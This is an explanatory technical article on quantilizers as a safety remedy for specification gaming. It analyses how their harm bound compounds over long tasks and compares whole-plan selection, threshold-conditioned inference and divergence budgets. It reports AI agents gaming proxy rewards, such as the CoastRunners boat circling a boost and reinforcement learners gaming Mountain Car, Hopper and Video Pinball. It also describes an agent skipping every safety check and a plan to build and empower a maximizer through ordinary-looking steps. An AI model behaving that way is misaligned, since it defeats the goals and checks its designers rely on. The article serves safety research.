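# Keeping mild optimization mild over long tasks: remedies for quantilizers and similar agents

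## What a quantilizer guarantees for one choice, and how the guarantee weakens over many

In AI safety, research on mild optimization aims to build agents that pursue an objective well without pushing it to an extreme. It responds to a common failure called specification gaming, in which designers give a system a score that omits something they care about, and the system reaches a high score by sacrificing whatever was omitted. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners travelled in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over, because a tall body moves fast as it falls.

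A maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring option, is the most exposed to this failure, since the highest score is often the one most inflated by a scoring mistake. A quantilizer is milder. It starts from a trusted way of acting, such as imitation of people, ranks the things a person might plausibly do by their score, and picks at random from the top few percent. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed the design in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. Carey calls it the first formal proposal against specification gaming. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum that hosted much of the discussion, classes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

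Quantilizers are attractive because Taylor proved that their unseen harm, on average, stays within a known multiple of the harm that the trusted way of acting would cause. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to list the harms, but it covers only one choice, and most useful work takes many. An agent that writes software or runs laboratory equipment picks an action, observes the result and picks again, perhaps hundreds of times. If it quantilizes each time, the multiple can grow with each step until the guarantee is worthless.

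### The guarantee for one choice

The base policy b is the trusted way of acting, and it assigns probability b(a) to each available option a. The proxy utility U(a) is the score the agent is told to raise. The hidden cost C(a) is harm that the proxy utility does not measure. It is never negative, and the designer need not know which options cause it. Its expected value under the base policy is κ (kappa), the average harm from acting in the trusted way.

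A q-quantilizer, for some fraction q between 0 and 1, ranks the options by U and keeps the best of them until their combined probability under b reaches q. It then samples from what it has kept, in proportion to b. Written out, with Q(a) for the quantilizer's own probability of choosing a:

- Q(a) = b(a)/q for every option above the cutoff;
- Q(a) = whatever probability is left over, for the option that straddles the cutoff;
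- Q(a) = 0 for every option below it.

With q = 1, the quantilizer is just the base policy b. As q shrinks toward 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to options the base policy might have produced. When q is not too small, a quantilizer is simple to build. It draws many options from b, scores them all, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Finding a single option above the cutoff takes about 1/q draws, so the work grows as q falls.

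MIRI illustrates the danger of a maximizer with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market even if that causes a crash. To see what quantilizing does to such an agent, consider an example with invented numbers, in which the base policy imitates a human trader. In 60% of cases the trader makes a small trade that earns 1, in 30% a better trade that earns 2, and in 9% a shrewd one that earns 4. In the remaining 1%, the trader earns 50 by setting off a crash, at a hidden cost of 100. Then κ is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

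| q | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost | Profit minus κ/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1% | 2.06 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.12 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 3.65 | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.60 | 10 | −1.40 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50 | 100 | −50 |

The hidden cost in each row equals κ/q, and κ/q is the most it can ever be. The reason takes three lines. By construction, no option has a Q(a) larger than b(a)/q. So the likelihood ratio Q(a)/b(a), which measures how many times more probable an option is under the agent than under the base policy, never exceeds 1/q. Multiply by the cost of each option and add up:

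E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q)·C(a) = κ/q.

The inequality holds because C(a) is never negative, so replacing each Q(a) with a number at least as large cannot lower the sum. A 0.1-quantilizer's average cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most 100 times, whatever the hidden cost is. The trader reaches this bound because the harm comes from the best-scoring option. If the harm had come from the small trades instead, a 0.1-quantilizer would have caused none of it.

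The last column of the table shows the net profit (profit minus harm, in the same units) that a designer could count on if they knew κ but not where the harm lay. It peaks at q = 0.4, where it is only slightly better than imitation. This is fairly typical, because stronger selection raises the expected score but also multiplies the harm the designer must allow for. Stronger selection therefore helps only when the base policy fairly often picks options that score far above its average.

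The quantilizer's guarantee does not extend to a rule that chooses at random among options scoring within 10% of the best, because that rule has no fixed limit on the likelihood ratio. If the near-best options make up a millionth of the base policy's probability, the rule makes them a million times more likely, and the expected cost can rise by the same factor.

Taylor's second result is that no strategy that keeps every likelihood ratio at or below 1/q earns more expected proxy utility than the quantilizer. Under this limit, each option a can receive a probability of at most b(a)/q. Expected proxy utility is highest when the best option gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is how the quantilizer works. Any other strategy gives a worse option some probability that could have gone to a better one.

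The cap is unavoidable if the hidden cost could be anything. If a strategy takes some option more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, and all the harm sits on that option, the strategy's expected cost exceeds κ/q. A strategy that gives any probability to something the base policy never does can do even worse, because that option could carry unlimited harm without adding anything to κ. Carey points out that this applies to many common algorithms that combine imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two, since they tend to settle on one best action. Where actions vary continuously, as the angles of a robot's joints do, any single action has probability zero under the base policy, so the possible hidden loss has no ceiling, however heavily the sum favors imitation.

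### What the guarantee assumes

The bound κ/q is useful only if κ, the base policy's expected loss, is small enough. A designer who wants q = 0.01 and can tolerate an expected loss of 1 needs a base policy with an expected loss of at most 0.01. The designer therefore has to estimate how much harm the trusted base policy does on average, which is somewhat easier than working out what the score left out. MIRI acknowledges that the result depends strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution.

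A good base policy makes many harmful actions unlikely. MIRI gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A person would almost never do this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either, even if the flawed score ranks it first. The same reasoning answers an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough." Such an agent might build a maximizer to do the job, since that is an excellent way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer will rarely do this if its base policy rarely hands decisions to a maximizer.

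The other condition, that hidden cost is never negative, can fail because ordinary actions may have large unseen effects, both good and bad. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when they do. Suppose half the things a person might do lead to a hidden gain of 1,000, and the other half to a hidden loss of 1,000. On average the person does no harm, but the guarantee counts only losses, so κ is 500. If the 10% of options with the best scores all lead to losses, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 1,000 every time. That is well within the guarantee's limit of κ/q, which is 5,000.

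### When the agent can lose benefits that nobody scored

Carey formalized this weakness as what he calls a robust reward problem. The designer's true objective is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward I, which it cannot. The agent also has demonstrations, which serve as the base policy. These must be "k-adequate," meaning that the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if the demonstrations show it. The agent should choose the strategy with the best worst case over every implicit reward that meets this condition.

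The winning strategy depends on how good and how bad the unseen part can be.

| Range of the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Worst-case expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | q-quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q |
| Never above c | q-quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator, whichever is higher | max U − c, or E_b[U] − k |
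| No limit in either direction | Imitator only | E_b[U] − k |

The top row is Taylor's original setting, with k in the role of κ. The second row comes from applying the same proof to the shortfall from c, which is never negative. The base policy's average shortfall is at most c + k, so the quantilizer's is at most (c + k)/q. This guarantee weakens quickly as the possible unseen benefits grow. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the hidden loss can be as large as 10 if there are no unseen benefits, 19 if they can reach 1, and 910 if they can reach 100.

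In the bottom row, only exact imitation of the base policy keeps a guarantee, and the proof shows that even a small deviation loses it. Any strategy that differs from the base policy must do something more often and something else less often. The first could carry a hidden loss and the second a hidden gain, sized to cancel under the base policy. Suppose the base policy splits its time evenly between two routines, one worth +m and the other −m in ways that nobody recorded. A strategy that spends 49% of its time on the first and 51% on the second loses 0.02m on average. Since m can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss.

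A limit on the likelihood ratio caps how much more often the agent does something, but it doesn't stop the agent from dropping a behavior entirely, and a quantilizer drops everything below its cutoff. For example, a nurse who chats with patients while changing their dressings may notice early signs of illness that no performance score tracks. A quantilizer that imitates the fastest tenth of nursing rounds could drop the chat. If the value of the chat has a known ceiling, the designer can include it in κ as a cost of omission and keep a weaker bound. Otherwise, the theory supports only imitation without optimization.

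Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that could be gamed. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive a car out of a valley quickly but earns reward for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward but earns reward for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the agent's reward is the game's score, but the designer also wants it not to collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The base policy came from recordings of people playing 901 episodes of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Quantilizers learned to copy the best-scoring fraction of the recordings.

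Reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed all three tasks and did badly on the true objective. Quantilizers did better than these agents on all three. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the guarantee applies, because its implicit reward can never be positive. Carey's explanation is that the experiments add errors that the theory leaves out, since the quantilizers saw only samples of the base policy and a neural network only approximated the selected distribution. The study is small, with five training runs for each quantilizer. The guarantee limits expected harm but does not imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation.

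To fit these games into the theory, Carey had to treat an entire way of playing as a single option. Each episode then counts as one choice, so the factor 1/q applies to the whole episode. This per-episode bound does not cover an agent that quantilizes separately at each move.

### Quantilizing at every step

Call one run of a task an episode, its number of steps the horizon T, and the full record of states and actions a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product. It contains the agent's probability of each action, and the environment's probability of each new state given the last state and action. Dividing the agent's product by the base policy's makes every environment term cancel, because the world responds in the same way to the same action whoever takes it. What remains is the product of T likelihood ratios, one for each step. If the agent quantilizes at every step, each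 ratio can be as large as 1/q, and the ratio for the whole trajectory can be as large as

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = q^(−T).

The single-choice proof still works with this number in place of 1/q, so the expected hidden cost of an episode is at most κ·q^(−T), where κ is now the base policy's expected cost over a whole episode. With q = 0.5, the factor q^(−T) passes a million after 20 steps. Even with q = 0.9, where the agent discards only the worst tenth of its options each time, the factor reaches about 37,600 after 100 steps. Each step can add ln(1/q) to the maximum log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. Averages of the ratio, such as the KL divergence, also grow and give weaker bounds.

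The guarantee weakens even over two rounds. In each round, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base policy names numbers uniformly at random. An agent that quantilizes each round with q = 1/8 always names a number above 0.875, while the base policy does so in both rounds in only one of every 64 episodes on average. A harm that occurs exactly when both numbers are above 0.875 is therefore 64 times as likely under the agent as under the base policy, whereas quantilizing a single choice with q = 1/8 makes a harm at most 8 times as likely.

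The agent in this example has in effect selected the top 1/64 of what the base policy does over the two rounds. In general, when an agent quantilizes step by step, the fraction q describes how mild each choice is, but selection over the whole episode may be far stronger than anyone chose.

### Costs that add up and harms that need a sequence

The factor q^(−T) is a ceiling, and plenty of harms come nowhere near it. What decides the matter is how the harm builds up.

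In some tasks, costs add up over independent rounds, and nothing the agent does in one round changes the situation it meets in the next. Grading unrelated loan applications is roughly like this, if each bad decision does separate damage. In round t, the agent's expected cost is at most κ_t/q, where κ_t is the base policy's expected cost in that round. Expected costs add, so the expected total is at most (κ_1 + … + κ_T)/q, which is κ/q. The factor stays at 1/q however long the episode is.

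Costs can also add up in a task where earlier actions decide which states come later. The agent may steer into states that the base policy rarely visits, and κ may be small only because those visits are rare. A bound still holds if the base policy's expected cost for the next step is at most κ1 in every state, including the rarely visited ones. Here κ1 is a single number for all states, unlike the round-by-round κ_t above. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most κ1/q at each step and Tκ1/q over T steps.

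This bound grows in proportion to the horizon, but it can be far looser than κ/q. For example, a robot carries liquids around a building for 100 steps. Its base policy never spills on dry floor. It spends on average one step in a thousand on a wet stretch, where it spills with probability 0.01 per step, at a cost of 1. The base policy's expected cost for the episode is 100 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001, so with q = 0.1, a designer who relied on κ/q would expect a cost of at most 0.01. But κ1 is 0.01, so Tκ1/q is 10. If the wet stretch is a shortcut and carrying the liquids quickly and carelessly scores best, the agent may spend nearly the whole episode there and spill once in every ten steps. The ratio limit still holds on each step, but the agent spends far more of its time on the wet stretch than the base policy does.

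Then there are harms that need a particular sequence of steps, each harmless without the others. For these the factor can reach q^(−T).

### Six checks

Suppose a task has six steps, with a safety check at each. At every step the base policy, which imitates a conscientious but fallible person, skips the check with probability 0.1, independently of earlier steps. Skipping saves time, so it scores best on the proxy utility. The agent causes harm, counted as 1, only if it skips all six checks, since any one of them would catch the problem.

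The base policy skips all six with probability 0.1^6, or one in a million, so κ = 0.000001. Now let a 0.1-quantilizer act at each step. Skipping is exactly the best-scoring tenth of the base policy's behavior, so the agent skips at all six steps, and the harm occurs in every episode, even though each skip is something a person would do one time in ten. A designer who applied the single-choice guarantee to the whole episode would have expected a risk of at most κ/q, or one in a hundred thousand. The quantilizer actually multiplies the base policy's risk by a million, which is q^(−6).

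Milder selection helps a good deal in so short an episode, though the same compounding is still visible.

| q | Chance of skipping each check | Chance of harm | Multiple of the base risk | Risk if κ/q applied to the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 in 531,441 | 1.9 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 in 15,625 | 64 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 in 64 | 15,625 | 1 in 200,000 |
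| 0.1 | 1 | certain | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Below q = 0.1 nothing gets worse, because the agent already skips every check and no event can be more probable than certain.

The result is very different if the agent stays the same but the harm changes. Suppose each skipped check causes rework, counted as a harm of 0.1, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The base policy skips 0.6 checks per episode on average, for an expected harm of 0.06. The 0.1-quantilizer skips all six, for a harm of 0.6, which is ten times as much and within the guarantee for independent rounds. Because the agent behaves identically in both versions, the designer can't tell from its conduct or its q whether the factor is ten or a million, and has to know something about the harm.

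One can try to recover a guarantee for the six checks by treating the harm as a cost that depends on the state, where the state includes a count of the checks skipped so far. All the harm then falls on the last step, in the state "five skipped already," where the base policy's expected cost is 0.1. So κ1 = 0.1, and the bound Tκ1/q comes to 6, which is true but useless for a harm that costs 1. The base policy is dangerous in that state, which makes κ1 large, but it was safe overall because it almost never got there.

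The example also assumes that the person's lapses are independent. Suppose instead that the person is careless all day on one day in ten and careful all day otherwise. The base policy then skips all six checks with probability 0.1. A step-by-step 0.1-quantilizer still causes the harm every time, but this is now only ten times as often as the base policy does. The factor was a million with independent lapses because they rarely coincide in people, while the quantilizer makes them coincide every time. Many human institutions use second signatures and repeated inspections, which work because careless people are seldom careless together. An agent that picks the quickest ordinary behavior at every stage removes that protection.

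Assuming that costs add up is therefore risky unless there is a reason for it. In one extreme thought experiment, a trading agent buys or sells a single share each minute, and its base policy does either with probability one half. Another computer records each trade as a bit and, after a million minutes, runs the resulting file as a program. One sequence of trades encodes a dangerous program. An agent that follows this sequence never takes an action at more than twice its usual rate, so if costs added up over the minutes, it would be at most twice as costly as the base policy. Yet it makes certain an outcome that the base policy would produce with probability 2^(−1,000,000). An agent that quantilized each minute on profit would have no tendency to encode the program, but the example shows that a limit on each step does not rule out such an outcome.

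The earlier defense against delegating to a maximizer weakens in the same way. The base policy hardly ever decides, in a single choice, to build a powerful optimizer and let it take over. Spread over a few hundred steps, though, the same plan becomes a series of ordinary actions, such as writing a function or starting a training run. An agent that compares each action with what a person might do next may find none of them unusual.

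Still, the compounding has a benefit. People would like agents to do things that no person would have done, such as finding a cure that has eluded everyone, and a policy that stays close to human behavior over the whole episode cannot easily do that. Suppose the base policy would find some excellent plan once in a billion episodes. If the likelihood ratio of the whole episode is capped at 100, the agent finds the plan at most once in ten million episodes. If a ratio of 100 is allowed at each of six steps, the episode's ratio can reach a trillion, which is more than enough to make the plan a certainty. It would also be enough to make an equally rare catastrophe a certainty, if the catastrophe scored as highly.

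## Selecting among whole plans instead of single steps

The single-choice proof holds for options of any size. An option can be one trade or a complete policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent will do in every situation that might come up during the episode. An agent that selects one complete policy and then follows it makes a single choice however many steps the episode has, so the factor 1/q applies only once.

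The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many complete policies from the base policy.
2. Estimate the expected proxy utility of each over the whole episode, usually by simulating it.
3. Keep the best-scoring fraction q.
4. Pick one of these at random and follow it to the end, with no further selection.

C(π) is the expected hidden cost of an episode in which the agent follows policy π. Its average over draws from the base policy is κ. The quantilizer picks each π with probability at most b(π)/q, so by the same argument as before, its expected cost is at most κ/q. The horizon T doesn't appear in this bound. The designer also doesn't need to assume anything about how harm builds up, because C(π) covers all harm in the episode, including harm that requires a particular sequence of steps.

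In the example of the six safety checks, step-by-step selection made the harm certain. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans causes it once in 100,000 episodes on average, which is the maximum possible rate for this quantilizer. It reaches that maximum because the plan that skips every check has the best score. The agent skips two checks in 84% of episodes and three or more in the rest. It skips 2.2 checks on average, compared with 0.6 for the base policy and 6 for the step-by-step agent, so it saves a little under a third of the extra time that step-by-step selection saves over the base policy.

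The game of naming two numbers has the same tradeoff. The base policy's average total score is 1. With q = 1/8, an agent that selects among pairs picks at random from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Compared with selecting in each round, this cuts the multiple on the harm from 64 to 8 but lowers the average total score from 1.88 to 1.67.

### Turning a randomized policy into fixed plans

A base policy that imitates people is random, since people in the same situation don't always do the same thing. To get plans it can rank, a program has to settle those random choices in advance. It can draw an action from the base policy for every situation that might arise. In practice it only has to fix the seed of its random number generator, which then determines the action in any situation the episode reaches. Following a freshly drawn seed is the same as following the base policy, so κ doesn't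 change.

There are several ways to settle the choices, however, and some are more useful than others. Suppose dry and wet mornings are equally likely, and a delivery driver takes the fast route half the time in either weather. The fast route earns 1 and the slow route earns 0, so the driver earns 0.5 on average. The table shows what a 0.5-quantilizer earns under three ways of drawing the driver's plans.

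| How a plan settles the two choices | Resulting plans (dry/wet) | Expected score with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate coin for each kind of morning | fast/fast, fast/slow, slow/fast, slow/slow | 0.75 |
| One coin, same route in either weather | fast/fast, slow/slow | 1 |
| One coin, opposite routes in dry and wet weather | fast/slow, slow/fast | 0.5 |

All three reproduce the driver's behavior exactly, so they share the same κ and the same ceiling of κ/q. Their gains differ because selection helps only when some plans have higher expected scores than others, and in the bottom row every plan has the same expected score. Taylor's proof that a quantilizer scores highest under its likelihood cap therefore holds only for a given list of plans, and a designer can do better by choosing a better list.

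A designer may link choices across alternative situations, such as a dry morning and a wet one, because only one of them happens in any episode. But linking choices at successive steps of the same episode changes the base policy. Using a single random draw for all six safety checks, for example, would describe a person who is careless all day, and would raise κ from one in a million to one in ten.

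### Separating good plans from good luck

A trajectory records both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, so ranking trajectories by score differs from ranking policies by expected score. The difference matters whenever luck affects the score.

Suppose a trader invests safely on 80% of days and earns 1 each time. On the other 20%, the trader buys long shots, which pay 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, so they earn 0.5 on average. Yet the best 1% of recorded days are all days when a long shot paid off. An agent that learns from those days buys long shots every day and earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.9 the trader averaged without selection.

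Ranking the policies by expected score puts safe investing first. But the agent has to simulate each candidate several times, with new random outcomes each time, to estimate its average score. With too few runs per candidate, some of the selection favors plans that were only lucky in simulation.

### Drawing the plans

A comment under *Explained Simply*, a LessWrong introduction to quantilizers, describes how to build one. The designer trains a policy they think is safe, such as a language model or an imitator of people, samples from it to estimate the score at the cutoff, then keeps sampling until an option beats the cutoff. When the options are whole plans, each sample is a full simulated episode. Finding a plan that beats the cutoff takes roughly 1/q episodes, or about 1,000 for q = 0.001, and estimating the cutoff takes more. If the designer aims for the top 1% but the estimated cutoff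 admits only the top 0.5%, the guaranteed limit on the agent's expected cost rises from 100κ to 200κ.

The same commenter suggests a simpler rule that is almost as good, which is to sample n options and take the best. Hidden cost is never negative, so the chosen candidate's cost is at most the sum of all n candidates' costs. Each candidate costs κ on average, so the expected cost of the chosen one is at most nκ. This proof doesn't depend on the scores, so the bound holds even if they are noisy or wrong. If the agent instead picks at random from the best m of n candidates, the same argument gives a bound of nκ/m, and there is no cutoff to estimate.

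A 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 have the same ceiling of 10κ, but the quantilizer's plans score higher on average. If plan scores follow a normal distribution, the quantilizer gains 1.75 standard deviations over the base policy and best-of-10 gains 1.54. The quantilizer makes every plan above its cutoff ten times as likely as the base policy does, while best-of-10 does this only for the very best plan and makes a plan at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely.

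Both rules need a simulator, since the agent must compare complete episodes before it carries one out. A poor simulator makes the agent less capable, because it picks plans that only look good. The cost bound is not weakened, provided that the agent carries out the chosen plan instead of replaying a recording of it. A plan reacts to what actually happens, as the base policy would with the same seed, while a recording is a fixed list of actions. If a delivery robot crossed a simulated road after twelve seconds because the road was clear, replaying the recording would send it across after twelve seconds even if a car was coming. The base policy would hardly ever step into traffic, so κ no longer limits the harm.

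Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at quantilization independently in 2017 while working on planning with a learned model of the world. Their proxy score is the model's predicted performance for a plan, and a maximizer would tend to find the plans whose performance the model overestimates most. Sampling from the better plans limits how far the agent can exploit the model's mistakes.

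The simulated episodes must also have no effects outside the simulation. An agent that compares ten ways of handling a customer complaint cannot send all ten replies. If the harms of separate episodes just added up, running ten for real would do 10κ of harm in total, the same as the ceiling for the chosen one. But real episodes usually affect one another, because the second starts in a world that the first has already changed. Ten individually reasonable payments to the same supplier can do harm that no single payment would. Whole-plan selection may not be available for work that nobody can rehearse realistically, such as negotiating with people or trading in a thin market.

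Designers can replace the sampling with polynomial-time planning if they know every state and transition of a task in advance and costs are assigned to individual states. However, the guarantee for this planning covers a narrower class of costs.

### Treating selection as inference

Drawing whole episodes until one passes the cutoff takes far too many draws when q is very small. An alternative is to train an agent whose step-by-step actions produce the same selection of episodes. Benjamin Kolb described this approach in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for AI Safety Camp 2025.

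Kolb starts from a threshold β on the episode's total score, which reinforcement learning calls the return. If a tenth of the base policy's episodes reach β, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose a random episode from that tenth. The agent therefore samples from the base policy's trajectories conditional on the return being at least β. This turns a control problem into an inference problem, that of working out what the base policy probably did given that the episode went well. Methods called "reinforcement learning as inference" already solve problems of this form, though they define going well differently.

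Write o for the event that the return reaches β. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action a in a state s, given o, is

p(a | s, o) = b(a | s) × p(o | s, a) / p(o | s).

Here p(o | s, a) is the probability that the base policy reaches the threshold if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The agent learns the logarithm of this probability with an adapted version of soft Q-learning.

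The likelihood ratio at each step is p(o | s, a)/p(o | s). In a deterministic environment, action a in state s leads to one known next state, so the numerator at one step equals the denominator at the next. When the ratios are multiplied over the episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the chance of success at the end, which is 1 or 0, divided by the chance at the start, which is q. The ratio for the whole episode is therefore at most 1/q, even though the agent adjusts its actions at every step.

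In the six-check example, suppose the threshold is two skipped checks, which the base policy reaches in 11.4% of episodes. The agent then skips the first check with probability 36%, compared with 10% for the base policy. Once it has skipped two, it acts as the base policy does, because any continuation meets the threshold. If it reaches the last two checks without having skipped any, it always skips both. It skips all six about once in 114,000 episodes.

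This method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. Whether the agent should seek more reward depends on how much it has already received, so the state has to include the running total. A hard threshold also gives many trajectories a probability of zero, which causes problems in training, so Kolb replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve that sharpens toward a strict cutoff during training. In its simplest form, the method amounts to capping the return, so that scoring above β gives the agent almost no additional reward.

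The argument fails when the environment is random. Suppose a trader must reach a daily target. On half of all days the morning goes well and ordinary trading is enough. On the other half the morning brings a loss, and only a rash bet can still reach the target. The bet always succeeds, and the trader makes it after 1% of bad mornings. The trader hits the target on 50.5% of days, so q is 0.505, and the designer expects at most about twice the trader's usual harm. But after a bad morning, the formula gives the rash bet a probability of 1, because no other action reaches the target. The agent makes the bet on half of all days, while the trader makes it on one day in 200. If the bet carries the hidden cost, the agent's expected cost is 100κ.

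The bad morning, which the agent did not cause, lowered the chance of success, and the agent then selected harder to compensate. In effect, it made a new selection each time its luck changed. Kolb points out that such a policy can also avoid risk. With a threshold of 5, an agent prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 20 or nothing, although the gamble is worth twice as much on average. Kolb expects soft Q-learning's adjustment for randomness to remove the risk-seeking, but writes that the new threshold would ideally need further adjustments, which are harder to make. Selecting among policies by their expected utility would avoid the problem, but Kolb sees no feasible way to divide that selection into separate action choices.

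### Experiments

Kolb proposed tests in standard reinforcement learning games with planted reward hacks, and on small language models trained against a reward model. In its report on the January to April 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp says Kolb's team of five implemented and evaluated several soft optimization methods that use a reference policy (another name for the base policy).

Carey made an earlier attempt at selecting whole episodes in 2019, using three simulated tasks. In theory, quantilizers select among complete policies, but Carey trained networks to copy recorded trajectories, ranked by the proxy score of the whole episode. The reported quantilizers kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%. For Mountain Car and Hopper, the network had only two layers of 20 nodes.

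As q fell, the proxy score rose in Mountain Car and Hopper, as the theory predicts, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. On the true objective, only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation, and the amount of data may help explain why. The top 1% of Hopper's 3,835 recordings is about 38 episodes, but it is 9 in Mountain Car and about 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn a game from.

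Training a network to copy selected episodes can also lose the guarantee, even when the selection was sound. Suppose a task has two safety checks, and half of the selected recordings skip only the first check while the other half skip only the second. A network whose input is only the current situation learns to skip each check half the time, so it skips both in a quarter of its episodes, although none of the recordings do. To keep the guarantee, the network's input has to include whatever information about earlier steps the later choices depend on, such as a count of the checks skipped so far.

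Carey did not test a quantilizer that selects at every step, so the experiments don't show how much safety whole-episode selection adds in practice or how much performance it loses.

### The square-root penalty

The loss of performance is easy to calculate for a task made of independent rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and the base policy's score in each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent that quantilizes every round with q = 0.1 gains about 175 in total.

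An agent that selects among whole plans ranks them by total score instead. Good and bad rounds largely cancel out, so the total over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of only 10, the square root of 100. The best tenth of plans beats the average by 1.755 × 10, or about 17.5. Over T rounds, whole-plan selection gains in proportion to √T and step-by-step selection in proportion to T, so over 10,000 rounds step-by-step selection gains 100 times as much.

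Making q smaller does little to close the gap, because very good totals are extremely rare. To match the step-by-step agent's 175, a whole-plan quantilizer would need a q of about 10^(−68).

| Selection over 100 rounds | Expected gain | Cost ceiling if harms add up over separate selections | Cost ceiling for any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, q = 0.1 | 17.5 | 10κ | 10κ |
| Whole plan, q = 0.01 | 26.7 | 100κ | 100κ |
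| Whole plan, q = 0.001 | 33.7 | 1,000κ | 1,000κ |
| Ten blocks of ten rounds, q = 0.1 for each block | 55.5 | 10κ | 10^10 κ |
| Every round separately, q = 0.1 | 175 | 10κ | 10^100 κ |

This is the difficulty behind Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the rounds are independent and the harms add up, the remedy is to quantilize each round separately, which gains ten times as much under the same ceiling of 10κ. Whole-plan selection gains less because it barely changes what happens in any one round. If the harm lies in the best-scoring 1% of each round's outcomes, the whole-plan agent causes it only about 1.5 times as often as the base policy, so most of the tenfold allowance goes unused. The allowance protects against harms that combine several rounds, so a designer who is sure there are none gives up performance for no benefit.

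Designers who are only partly sure how harms combine can group the steps into blocks and select a whole plan for each block. They then assume that harms add up between blocks but may take any form within one. Ten blocks of ten rounds gain 55.5, about three times as much as a single plan for the whole episode. A software agent might treat each feature it writes as a block, if a bad sequence of steps could ruin one feature but two features could not combine to do damage. The old problem returns if blocks depend on each other. Another commenter on *Explained Simply* describes an agent that quantilizes each day of stock trading as a separate episode, where correlations between days can multiply into something worse. An episode therefore has to be long enough to contain any sequence of steps that the designer fears.

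Long episodes also make it harder to find a suitable base policy. Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of open problems in AI alignment, wrote that the main problem with quantilizers is finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from but whose top 1% will probably solve the task. When a quantilizer selects among whole plans, the base policy must sometimes complete the entire task unaided. If it completes each of 20 necessary stages with probability 0.8, it finishes the task in 1.2% of attempts, and a 0.01-quantilizer can succeed every time. With 100 such stages, the base policy finishes about twice in ten billion attempts. The 0.01-quantilizer would then succeed at most once in 49 million episodes, whereas an agent that ensured the success of each stage in turn would finish every time.

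## Choosing how to measure an episode's distance from the base policy

Selecting among whole plans needs a simulator, and the agent does all its selecting before the episode begins. Many tasks call for an agent that keeps selecting as it works. Such an agent can still have a guarantee for the whole episode if its designer sets a divergence budget B, which limits its total departure from the base policy. The agent uses part of the budget whenever it favors an action more than the base policy would, and once the budget is gone it must follow the base policy until the episode ends.

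How much harm a budget allows depends on how the designer measures distance from the base policy. The usual measures are the maximum log-ratio, chi-squared divergence and KL divergence. For a quantilizer they amount to the same number, but for other policies a KL budget can permit a rare disaster 20,000 times as often as an equal budget on the maximum log-ratio.

### How departures add up over an episode

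The environment's probabilities cancel out of a trajectory's likelihood ratio, which leaves the product of the ratios at each step. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

ln L = Σ_t ln( π(a_t | h_t) / b(a_t | h_t) ).

Here L is the trajectory's likelihood ratio, π is the agent's policy, and h_t is everything that happened before step t. The agent can track L without a model of the world, because at each step it only has to compare the probabilities that π and the base policy gave its action.

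KL divergence is the average of this sum over the agent's own episodes. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the KL divergence of an episode splits into the KL divergences of its steps:

KL(episode) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|h_t) ‖ b(·|h_t) ) ].

Under the chain rule for KL, an episode's divergence is the sum of the steps' divergences, each weighted by how often the agent reaches that situation. For the maximum log-ratio, the composition rule in *Shifted Composition III* (2024) is stricter. It takes a supremum where the chain rule takes an average, so the designer adds up the worst case at every step. For chi-squared divergence, if the steps are independent, 1 + χ² for the episode is the product of its values for the individual steps, so ln(1 + χ²) adds across steps.

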